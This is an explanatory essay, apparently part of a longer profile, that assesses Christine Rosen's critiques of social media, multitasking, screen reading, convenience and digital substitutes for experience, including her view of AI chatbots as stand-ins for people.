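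According to the essay in *The New Atlantis*, the companies had planned it this way. Rosen cited B. J. Fogg, a Stanford researcher who studied how such sites persuade people to take part. According to *The New Scientist*'s summary of his work, the trick was to make users earn friends, compliments and status through activities that improved the site. Rosen now put much of the blame on design, whereas in 2004 she had blamed daters for their lack of self-restraint.

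Rosen feared that easy contact would make people value the harder kind less, though she didn't think anyone mistook 800 contacts for 800 friends. She had little evidence for this fear. A survey of 184 people at Brigham Young University found that heavy users of social networking sites felt less involved in their communities, but people who already felt left out may have used the sites more. The teacher of a course on social networking at a small Massachusetts college told her that the sites helped students keep their friends when they moved away. By her own account, Facebook friends tended to be people whom users already knew offline, which doesn't fit her picture of rootless individuals gathering online.

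Her evidence on privacy was better. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed students about Facebook. Among those who worried most about a stranger knowing their address and class schedule, about 40 percent had posted their schedule, about 22 percent their address, and almost 16 percent both.

The "narcissism" of the title recalls Christopher Lasch's *The Culture of Narcissism* (1979), which Rosen had discussed in *What Did Christopher Lasch Get Right/Wrong in The Culture of Narcissism?* Lasch thought narcissism was typical of his age. The psychologist Sara Konrath later reviewed the research and found that narcissism rose among college students from the late 1970s to 2010 while empathy fell. That rise began about 25 years before Facebook, so social networks can't have started it, though they may have added to it.

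In November 2024 Rosen told the Hoover Institution how she became worried. She said she had begun studying these technologies more than 20 years earlier, when she looked at Myspace and talked to early Facebook employees and researchers. She had expected them to talk about making life more fun. Instead, in her paraphrase, they said, "we want to control human behavior, we want to know everything about you." She thought they had good intentions and mainly wanted to build a profitable business, but their fascination with behavior bothered her.

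Facebook launched in 2004, so any conversation with an employee more than 20 years before the interview would have to date from the company's first months. The 2007 essay quotes no Facebook employees, and Fogg's remarks are the closest it comes to what she remembers. She may well have had the conversations a little later than she recalled. Either way, they can't explain her move away from bioethics, because she was already writing about dating sites when Facebook started. They fit better with the later change in her argument, from careless users to companies that set out to shape what users do.

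### Multitasking and reading

In 2008 Rosen published two essays about attention. *The Myth of Multitasking* argues that people who think they are doing several things at once are really switching between them, and that each switch hurts their performance. René Marois, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, had used brain scans to find what he called a "response selection bottleneck." When people must respond to several things at once, the brain loses time deciding which to deal with first.

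Distraction also impairs learning. Russell Poldrack, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that people who learned something while distracted relied on the striatum, a part of the brain involved in picking up new skills. Undistracted people used the hippocampus, which stores and recalls information. The distracted learners were less flexible in using what they had learned.

Some of her other figures are weaker. She reports that office workers took an average of 25 minutes to return to a task after an interruption, but they may have done other useful work in that time. She also repeats a claim, from a BBC report on research paid for by the computer company Hewlett-Packard, that e-mail and phone calls lower workers' IQ by more than twice as much as marijuana does. An analyst's estimate that the problem cost the American economy $650 billion a year is too broad to check.

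The essay's larger prediction was that young people raised on media multitasking would gain information and lose wisdom, which Rosen feared. The Kaiser Family Foundation had found that the share of media time people spent on more than one medium at once rose from 16 percent in 1999 to 26 percent in 2005. The experiments can't prove her prediction, because they measured distraction's immediate effects, not lasting harm. David Meyer of the University of Michigan, an expert whom she cited, thought people could learn to switch tasks better with training. Rosen also had a moral reason for concern that doesn't depend on brain scans. She quotes William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist, who called the ability to bring back a wandering attention "the very root of judgment, character, and will."

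*People of the Screen*, published that fall, applies this concern to books. Rosen argues that readers of a novel have to accept the author's authority. Because they can't change the story, they get away from themselves for a while and come to understand other people. On a screen they are in charge, so they search for what they want and leave when they have it. A British Library report had found that both students and teachers "power browse" through titles and abstracts. A 2007 report from the National Endowment for the Arts, a federal agency, found that nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 24 read no books for pleasure.

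She also tested Amazon's Kindle e-reader by continuing Dickens's *Nicholas Nickleby* on it. She found the gray display easy to get used to, but she looked up Dickens on Wikipedia, followed a link about one of his short stories, and 20 minutes later still hadn't gone back to the novel. Her experience shows the effect of a web connection more than of reading on a screen.

Rosen ended by predicting that the paper book would be "phased out" and that a vague "screen savvy" would replace literacy. She was wrong about paper, since Americans still buy far more printed books than e-books, but right about the decline in reading. *The Decline in Reading for Pleasure over 20 Years of the American Time Use Survey* (Jessica Bone and colleagues, 2025) found that 28 percent of Americans read for pleasure on an average day in 2004 and only 16 percent in 2023. The survey counted e-books and audiobooks, so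 a move away from paper can't explain the fall. Screens are an obvious possible cause, though the survey doesn't prove that they are responsible.

The decline was also steeper among people with less income and education. Rosen had expected this too. She had cited sociologists at Northwestern University who foresaw a small "reading class," and had argued that the gap between homes with a love of books and homes without one would matter more than the gap in access to computers.

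### The case against convenience

Rosen wrote less about technology for *The New Atlantis* after 2008, but she returned to it in *The Imperfectionist* (2013), a long review of Evgeny Morozov's *To Save Everything, Click Here*. Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, attacked what he called "solutionism," the habit of looking for a technical fix without first asking whether there is a problem. Solutionists treat inefficiency, secrecy and ambiguity as defects, although politics and private life may depend on them.

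*Evgeny Morozov is Not Impressed* (2013), published by ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, took solutionism to mean the belief that the world needs fixing, and said that opposing it made Morozov a critic of nearly everyone. Rosen read him more narrowly and more fairly. To explain his attack on "gamification," the use of points and rewards to encourage good behavior, she imagined a game that awarded points for shoveling an elderly neighbor's driveway. The snow would get cleared, but the person shoveling would be working for a reward and no longer out of duty.

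She also argued that people who live in a "convenience culture" learn to treat every limit as a technical problem to overcome. When their devices work smoothly, she wrote, they have no occasion to think about how they use them. She contrasted this with Buddhist teaching, which treats discomfort as part of a full life, and ended with the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who rejects comfort and asks for poetry, danger and freedom.

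She was less convinced by Morozov's remedies. Santa Monica had installed parking meters that reset when a car left, so that the next driver couldn't use the leftover time. Morozov wanted the meters to let departing drivers choose whether to leave their time to a stranger or give it up to the city, hoping they would start thinking about public costs. Rosen doubted that a parking meter could make anyone more thoughtful about Facebook. She also asked why engineers should be forming people's character when families and local communities might do it better. The journalist Jonathan Last (2013), in *The Great Christine Rosen Is BACK*, thought this might be the central issue, because the state and technology were both taking over authority from such institutions.

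Rosen also defended Nicholas Carr, whose book *The Shallows* (2010) is about how the Internet is changing the way people read and think. Morozov accused Carr of treating "the Internet" as one fixed thing. Rosen agreed that Carr could be more precise, but objected to Morozov's grouping him with technology's cheerleaders. She had a stake in the question because her own essays generalize as freely as Carr's. She admitted this, calling herself a historian who had "no doubt committed heinous acts of Internet-centrism" and could be sentimental about old books and letters. A year earlier, in *Electronic Intimacy* (2012), she had written about a friendship from music school that she had kept up by mail.

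Her complaint that Morozov was better at diagnosis than at cure applies to her too. She wanted schools to teach the history of technology so that people would learn humility, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which inconveniences are worth keeping. In her egocasting essay she had quoted a father whose son used to stay up late for his favorite shows and was getting C's and D's. After the family bought a TiVo, the boy slept more and his grades improved. Waiting for his shows had done him no good, and a critic of convenience needs some way to distinguish that kind of waiting from the kind that teaches patience.

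## The Extinction of Experience and her view of AI

Eleven years after reviewing Morozov, Rosen (2024) combined her scattered complaints about phones, websites and convenience into a single argument in *The Extinction of Experience*. Norton published the book in the United States on September 10, 2024, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Extinction of Experience*, and Bodley Head published it in Britain the next year. The British edition changed the subtitle from "Being Human in a Disembodied World" to "Reclaiming Our Humanity in a Digital World."

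Parts of the text seem to be years older than that. Rosen writes that Google "now offers" schools virtual field trips through Expeditions, a program it closed in 2021. She calls the weather app Dark Sky popular, though Apple had shut it down by the start of 2023. She dates a remark by the head of Facebook's data team to "a few years ago," but it is from 2012.

She also drafted a chapter on religious faith but dropped it. She told the Hoover Institution that it had become too complicated and "very theological," but that writing it had helped her with the secular argument. She said that people can't fully control their bodies and that coming to terms with this is part of growing into a whole person. Readers have since asked her to put the chapter in the paperback.

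### How experiences disappear

The title comes from the naturalist Robert Michael Pyle, who worried about children who never got muddy or ran around in forests. He asked whether they would care as adults if a species died out, since they wouldn't know what they were missing. Rosen thinks people can lose human habits in the same way. She told Deseret News in 2025 that if nobody notices the loss while it is happening, "no one will care" by the time it is complete.

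Rosen blames what she calls "mediating technologies," the devices and software that come between people and the world. Her list includes phones, smart speakers, wearable sensors and virtual reality, along with the algorithms and platforms behind them. They generally leave the original experience available but offer an easier substitute, which people usually take. A shopper uses the self-checkout instead of talking to a cashier, or a driver follows the GPS without learning the route. With less practice, people get worse at the original activity. It starts to feel slow or risky, so they avoid it even more, and eventually a generation grows up that has hardly done it.

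Face-to-face conversation is her main example. Children learn to read expressions by practicing with the people around them, and Rosen thinks they learn basic civility the same way. Public space is another example. Strangers in a tavern or a bowling alley used to have to get along, and over time they developed norms for doing so. Now they can retreat into their screens, a complaint she had already made about cell phone users in 2004.

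Rosen begins her discussion of waiting with Disney World. When she was a child in Florida, families stood in its long lines with nothing to do. When she went back as an adult, the lines had screens and constant entertainment, and she concluded that designers treat waiting as a defect to remove. She argues that people who are used to instant results on a screen get angry sooner at slow clerks and slow traffic. She points to the rise in road rage, but that has other possible causes, such as heavy traffic.

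Tal Fortgang makes a better version of this argument in *Waiting Was the Hardest Part*, an admiring review in the Washington Free Beacon. Fortgang considers road rage a side issue because becoming an impatient person is a harm in itself. This argument doesn't depend on crime figures, but it will only convince readers who already think patience is a virtue.

Rosen's claim that young people are worse at reading faces needs figures, and she doesn't have them. "I can't cite data about this," she said in the Hoover interview. She relied instead on people in diplomacy, business and education, who told her they now have to teach younger people skills that earlier generations took for granted. Their testimony is some evidence, but older people have often complained about the manners of the young, and these witnesses were comparing today's beginners with their memories of earlier ones.

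The last step, that people stop missing what they have never known, fits her observations badly. In the same interview she said that Generation Z gave her some hope. When young people go out to dinner, they pile their phones in the middle of the table, and the first to pick one up pays the bill. They buy vinyl records, and they resist being tracked by an employer more than her generation did. Most of them can barely remember a time before smartphones, yet some evidently feel that something is missing. The claim may hold for a child who has never seen a forest, but nearly everyone has had at least one good conversation and so can miss having them.

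### What the reviewers objected to

Even sympathetic reviewers had doubts about the evidence. Fortgang wrote that Rosen uses social science "to the extent possible, which is minimal," and relies mostly on clear reasoning. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Scandal of Tech Criticism* (2025) agreed with nearly everything she said but still found the book unpersuasive. It argued that her appeals to what everybody knows convince only readers who already agree, and that the studies she cites prove things that no study needs to prove. One of her examples linked family dinners averaging 16.4 minutes, rather than almost 20, to a greater risk of children being overweight.

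The first half of this objection is fair, since nobody needs a journal article to learn that smiles are pleasant. The second half goes too far, because whether teenagers have become worse at reading faces is a factual question, and a good study could change a skeptic's mind. Rosen's argument is weak here because she cites studies for the obvious claims but none for this one.

In *We Still Live in the Physical World*, Virginia Postrel (2024) was much harsher. She praised the chapter on face-to-face contact but called the book "riddled with contradictions, cherry-picked examples, and question begging." Rosen asks whether something is wrong when 53 percent of people aged 16 to 22 would rather lose their sense of smell than their favorite technology. Postrel traced the figure to a 2011 press release from an advertising company. She also pointed out that people might give up smell rather than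 reading or indoor plumbing, so the answer is weak evidence about phones in particular.

Another of Rosen's statistics has a similar weakness. She reports that the phrase "you had to be there" became steadily more common in print from the 1960s until 2012, then dropped sharply. The share of Americans using smartphones jumped from 31 to 44 percent that same year. Rosen suggests that people with smartphones now feel they can be anywhere. But the popularity of one phrase in books is very weak evidence about how people live.

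Postrel also accused Rosen of a double standard. Rosen regrets in the book that people text when they might have phoned, but Postrel argued that a phone call is a disembodied voice that interrupts whoever is in the room, while a video call at least shows the other person's face. Rosen herself had made the same complaint about phone calls twenty years earlier.

Postrel argued that Americans haven't forgotten their bodies, citing record numbers of hikers, campers and runners, and people who learn woodworking from YouTube. The hikers, campers and runners don't prove much, because someone can run on Saturday and spend the rest of the week looking at a phone. The woodworkers are a better counterexample, because they use a screen to learn a physical skill, which Rosen's account of substitution doesn't obviously explain.

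Mathis Bitton defended her method in The Dispatch's *Raging Against the Experience Machine*, saying the book is closer to a series of impromptus than to a sequential argument. No single example would bother anyone, but together they describe a "flatter, emptier, colder world." That may explain why so many readers recognized their own lives in the book. Still, the strength of anecdotes as evidence depends on how the author chose them, and an equally long list of people who had found friends, crafts or spouses online would support the opposite conclusion.

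Another objection is that Rosen never says precisely what is new. In *Christine Rosen’s ‘Extinction of Experience’ bemoans digital technology*, Becca Rothfeld (2024) observed that Rosen's definition of technology is only a list. Letters let people avoid meeting face to face for centuries before e-mail, and a German tract of 1796 condemned reading as an addictive habit that people took even to the toilet. Rothfeld shared Rosen's dislike of life online but thought the book "a grab bag of complaints." Penguin, the British publisher, nevertheless quoted a compliment from the review in its advertising, next to Steven Poole's description of Rosen in *The Guardian* as "a civilised and scholarly writer."

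Rosen's partial answer is that platforms adjust what they show each person in real time to influence behavior, which a novel or a television schedule couldn't do. This is a real difference, but it applies to social media and not to GPS, e-readers or typing, which she also criticizes.

The difference matters most for her largest claim, that people can no longer assume they share a reality. She cites Matthew Wright, who blocked traffic at the Hoover Dam with an armored truck in 2018 because of a conspiracy theory he had read about online. Another believer, who joined the attack on the Capitol in 2021, told the FBI it was as if he had already "watched a movie" of events. Rosen admits that these cases are extreme. Postrel noted that widespread literacy also broke up a consensus during the Reformation, and Rothfeld doubted that serfs and lords had ever shared much reality.

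### The experience machine

Rosen takes her best-known philosophical example from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes on their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether readers would plug in for life. In a 1989 version, he stated explicitly that users would forget having plugged in.

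Nozick expected people to refuse. He was arguing against the view that only how life feels from the inside can make it good or bad for the person living it. If that were true, plugging in would be the obvious choice. Since most people don't want to, they seem to care about actually doing things as well as the feeling of doing them.

Rosen instead uses the example to suggest that the answer may be changing. "I'm not so sure," she writes of the assumption that most people would say no. In the Hoover interview she described an update of Nozick's experiment in which researchers offered a pill instead of a machine. More people, "several generations on," said they would consider it. She took this as a sign that people are becoming willing to live in a virtual reality.

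She almost certainly had in mind a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. To test whether people rejected the machine because it was so strange and invasive, they also offered less artificial options, including an "experience pill" and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 29 percent accepted the machine and 53 percent accepted the experience pill.

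This doesn't support Rosen. Both figures come from the same study, so the rise from 29 to 53 percent is a difference between two offers, not between two generations. The pill is also a different kind of offer because it changes how people feel, much as a stimulant might, while they go on seeing and living in the real world. Someone who takes it is choosing pleasure over feelings that suit the situation, and isn't choosing a simulated life.

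Most people still say they would refuse to enter the experience machine. When Dan Weijers tested Nozick's original version in 2014, 84 percent refused. Bitton writes that students today "often side with the experience machine," but he names no survey. Attitudes may have changed between generations, but nobody has shown that they have. Philosophers only began polling people about the machine in earnest in the last twenty years or so, and there seems to be no survey from the 1970s to compare with.

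Rosen could have found better support in two other experiments. Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine that they were already connected to a machine and could leave. Far fewer chose reality than in Nozick's version. Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had spent half her life in a machine and had most of her best experiences there, and 55 percent chose the machine. People seem to prefer whatever life they are used to. This is close to Pyle's idea, and it suggests that a generation brought up on simulations might not want to leave them.

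But it creates a difficulty for Rosen too. Philosophers cite the same results to argue that people refuse the machine because they are attached to the status quo, not because reality is better. If habit explains why some people want to stay in a simulation, it may also explain why Rosen, who grew up without digital devices, prefers the world she knew. To answer that, she needs to show that real experience is better without relying on what people say they want.

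### Reality privilege

Rosen disagrees with Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley investor who says that a small share of people enjoy "reality privilege." They live among beautiful places and fascinating people, so they think others should spend less time online. For most of humanity, he says, the online world is or will be "immeasurably richer" than their physical surroundings. On this view, telling them to log off reflects privilege, and it would be more helpful to build them a better digital world.

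Rosen told the Hoover Institution that this bothered her "to my core." She thinks it leads to two classes of people. Those with good health insurance will talk to a human therapist every week, while those without it will get a chatbot. In her view, the simulation will reach children, the old, the sick and the poor first, because their reality is hardest. She said our obligation is to improve that reality. She added that spending all day in a headset would harm their bodies, that Andreessen would profit from the companies selling it, and that he wouldn't want such a life for his own children.

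Part of Rosen's criticism doesn't apply to Andreessen's argument. She describes a future in which somebody "slaps" headsets on the poor and takes away their freedom, but he is defending people who choose to be online. Earlier in the interview, she had also accepted a small version of his argument when she said that many children are safer playing a video game at home than being out on the street unattended, which makes the game the better option for them.

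Rosen's reply works better against Andreessen's remedy. Some people do have bleak lives, but that is a reason to improve those lives, and he gives no reason to think a simulation should come first. If a simulation kept people content, it could even reduce the pressure to repair their neighborhoods.

The strength of Rosen's therapy example depends on what the chatbot replaces. She said that patients with a human therapist would "probably get better sooner," which may be true, but a patient who can't afford one is often choosing between a chatbot and nothing. Her objection is much stronger when an institution takes away human contact that people already had. The book describes a nursing home resident who finds robots doing the staff's work. This kind of change doesn't make residents' lives richer, and the savings go to someone else.

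### Her remedies

Rosen no longer thinks that individual habits, such as a weekly day without screens, are enough. She wants people to be more like the Amish, the Christian communities known for limiting modern technology, though she says this is "a little tongue in cheek" and that nobody has to give up zippers. She admires how the Amish decide whether to adopt a new tool. The community meets and asks how the tool will change family life and the private space of the home, whether it brings in values that would undermine their own, and whether they need it or merely want it.

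These are good questions, but the Amish, unlike most Americans, also have a community with the authority to act on the answers. Rosen recognizes that a parent who decides a twelve-year-old shouldn't have a smartphone still has to deal with a class in which everyone else has one. She says holding out works only if a committed group of parents does it together.

Her two main policies address this problem. She supports "bell to bell" bans, which keep phones away from students for the whole school day, and she wants conservatives to work with teachers' unions on them, although she does not admire the unions. A school is the closest thing most families have to an Amish meeting, because it can decide for everyone at once so that no child is left out.

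The other is an age limit for social media. As a conservative, she expects most federal solutions to create more problems, but she makes an exception here because the country already protects children from alcohol and requires drivers to have a license. She wants to punish companies that let underage children in, just as the authorities would close a shop that sold alcohol to minors. In the Hoover interview she praised a bill sponsored by Senators Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat. She didn't give its title, but her description best fits the Kids Off Social Media Act, which would bar children under 13 from having accounts.

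Rosen doesn't address the main drawback of such a law, which is that companies must check ages to keep children out, and that usually means asking adults for proof too. She has worried about privacy since her first article for *The New Atlantis*, and in the same interview she complained about how much data companies collect on children.

Rosen would leave nearly everything to adults' own choice. Her one exception is employer surveillance, which she told Deseret News now reaches into people's homes and changes how they behave. She also thinks churches should keep phones out, even for reading scripture.

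Rosen ends the book by calling for limits on the "more extreme, transformative projects" of technology's enthusiasts. Bitton found this oddly mild after 200 pages about losses, and wondered whether digital technology in general needed limits. He has a point, because most of what Rosen mourns, from handwriting to finding a restaurant by chance, has disappeared through ordinary products rather than extreme projects such as brain implants.

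### Artificial intelligence

She discusses AI mainly as a substitute for people. Besides the therapy chatbot, she mentions companies that want to comfort grieving families by building chatbots from the data their dead relatives left behind. She also prefers a local weather forecaster to a phone app's automated forecast, because the forecaster knows the region and can correct the computer's obvious mistakes.

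The forecaster is the weaker example. Anyone can compare the forecaster's and the app's predictions with the actual weather, and if the app became more accurate, Rosen would lose her reason for preferring the human. It is much harder to measure whether talking to an imitation of a dead parent helps a person grieve or keeps them from grieving, so her question about what people are giving up is more useful there.

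In November 2024 she told the Hoover Institution that the arrival of AI had helped public debate in one respect. People had embraced social media without asking the questions the Amish ask, and now they were starting to ask them. She also complained of "a lot of fear mongering" and "a lot of ignorant discussion about AI," without saying whom she meant. When her interviewer said that AI was coming "like a tsunami" and asked if she was optimistic, she said she was, cautiously, but both of her reasons were about Generation Z rather than AI.

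She didn't say in that interview whether AI might escape human control or cause a catastrophe. In the book's author's note, she writes that "we" includes every embodied person until, among other possibilities, "artificial general intelligence supplants us all." This is a wry aside about AI that could match people at most tasks, and she doesn't build an argument on it. Her case for limits doesn't depend on such a threat. She would still object to a society that plugged into Nozick's machine, even though the machine works perfectly and harms nobody.

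Some of Rosen's AEI colleagues address a different worry about AI. Jim Harper (2026) argues in *The Essential Reason AI Will Not Kill Us* that AI would have no reason or impulse to harm people. James Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to risk and disruption. Rosen shares their impatience with fearmongering, but she thinks even a harmless technology has to justify its place in people's lives.
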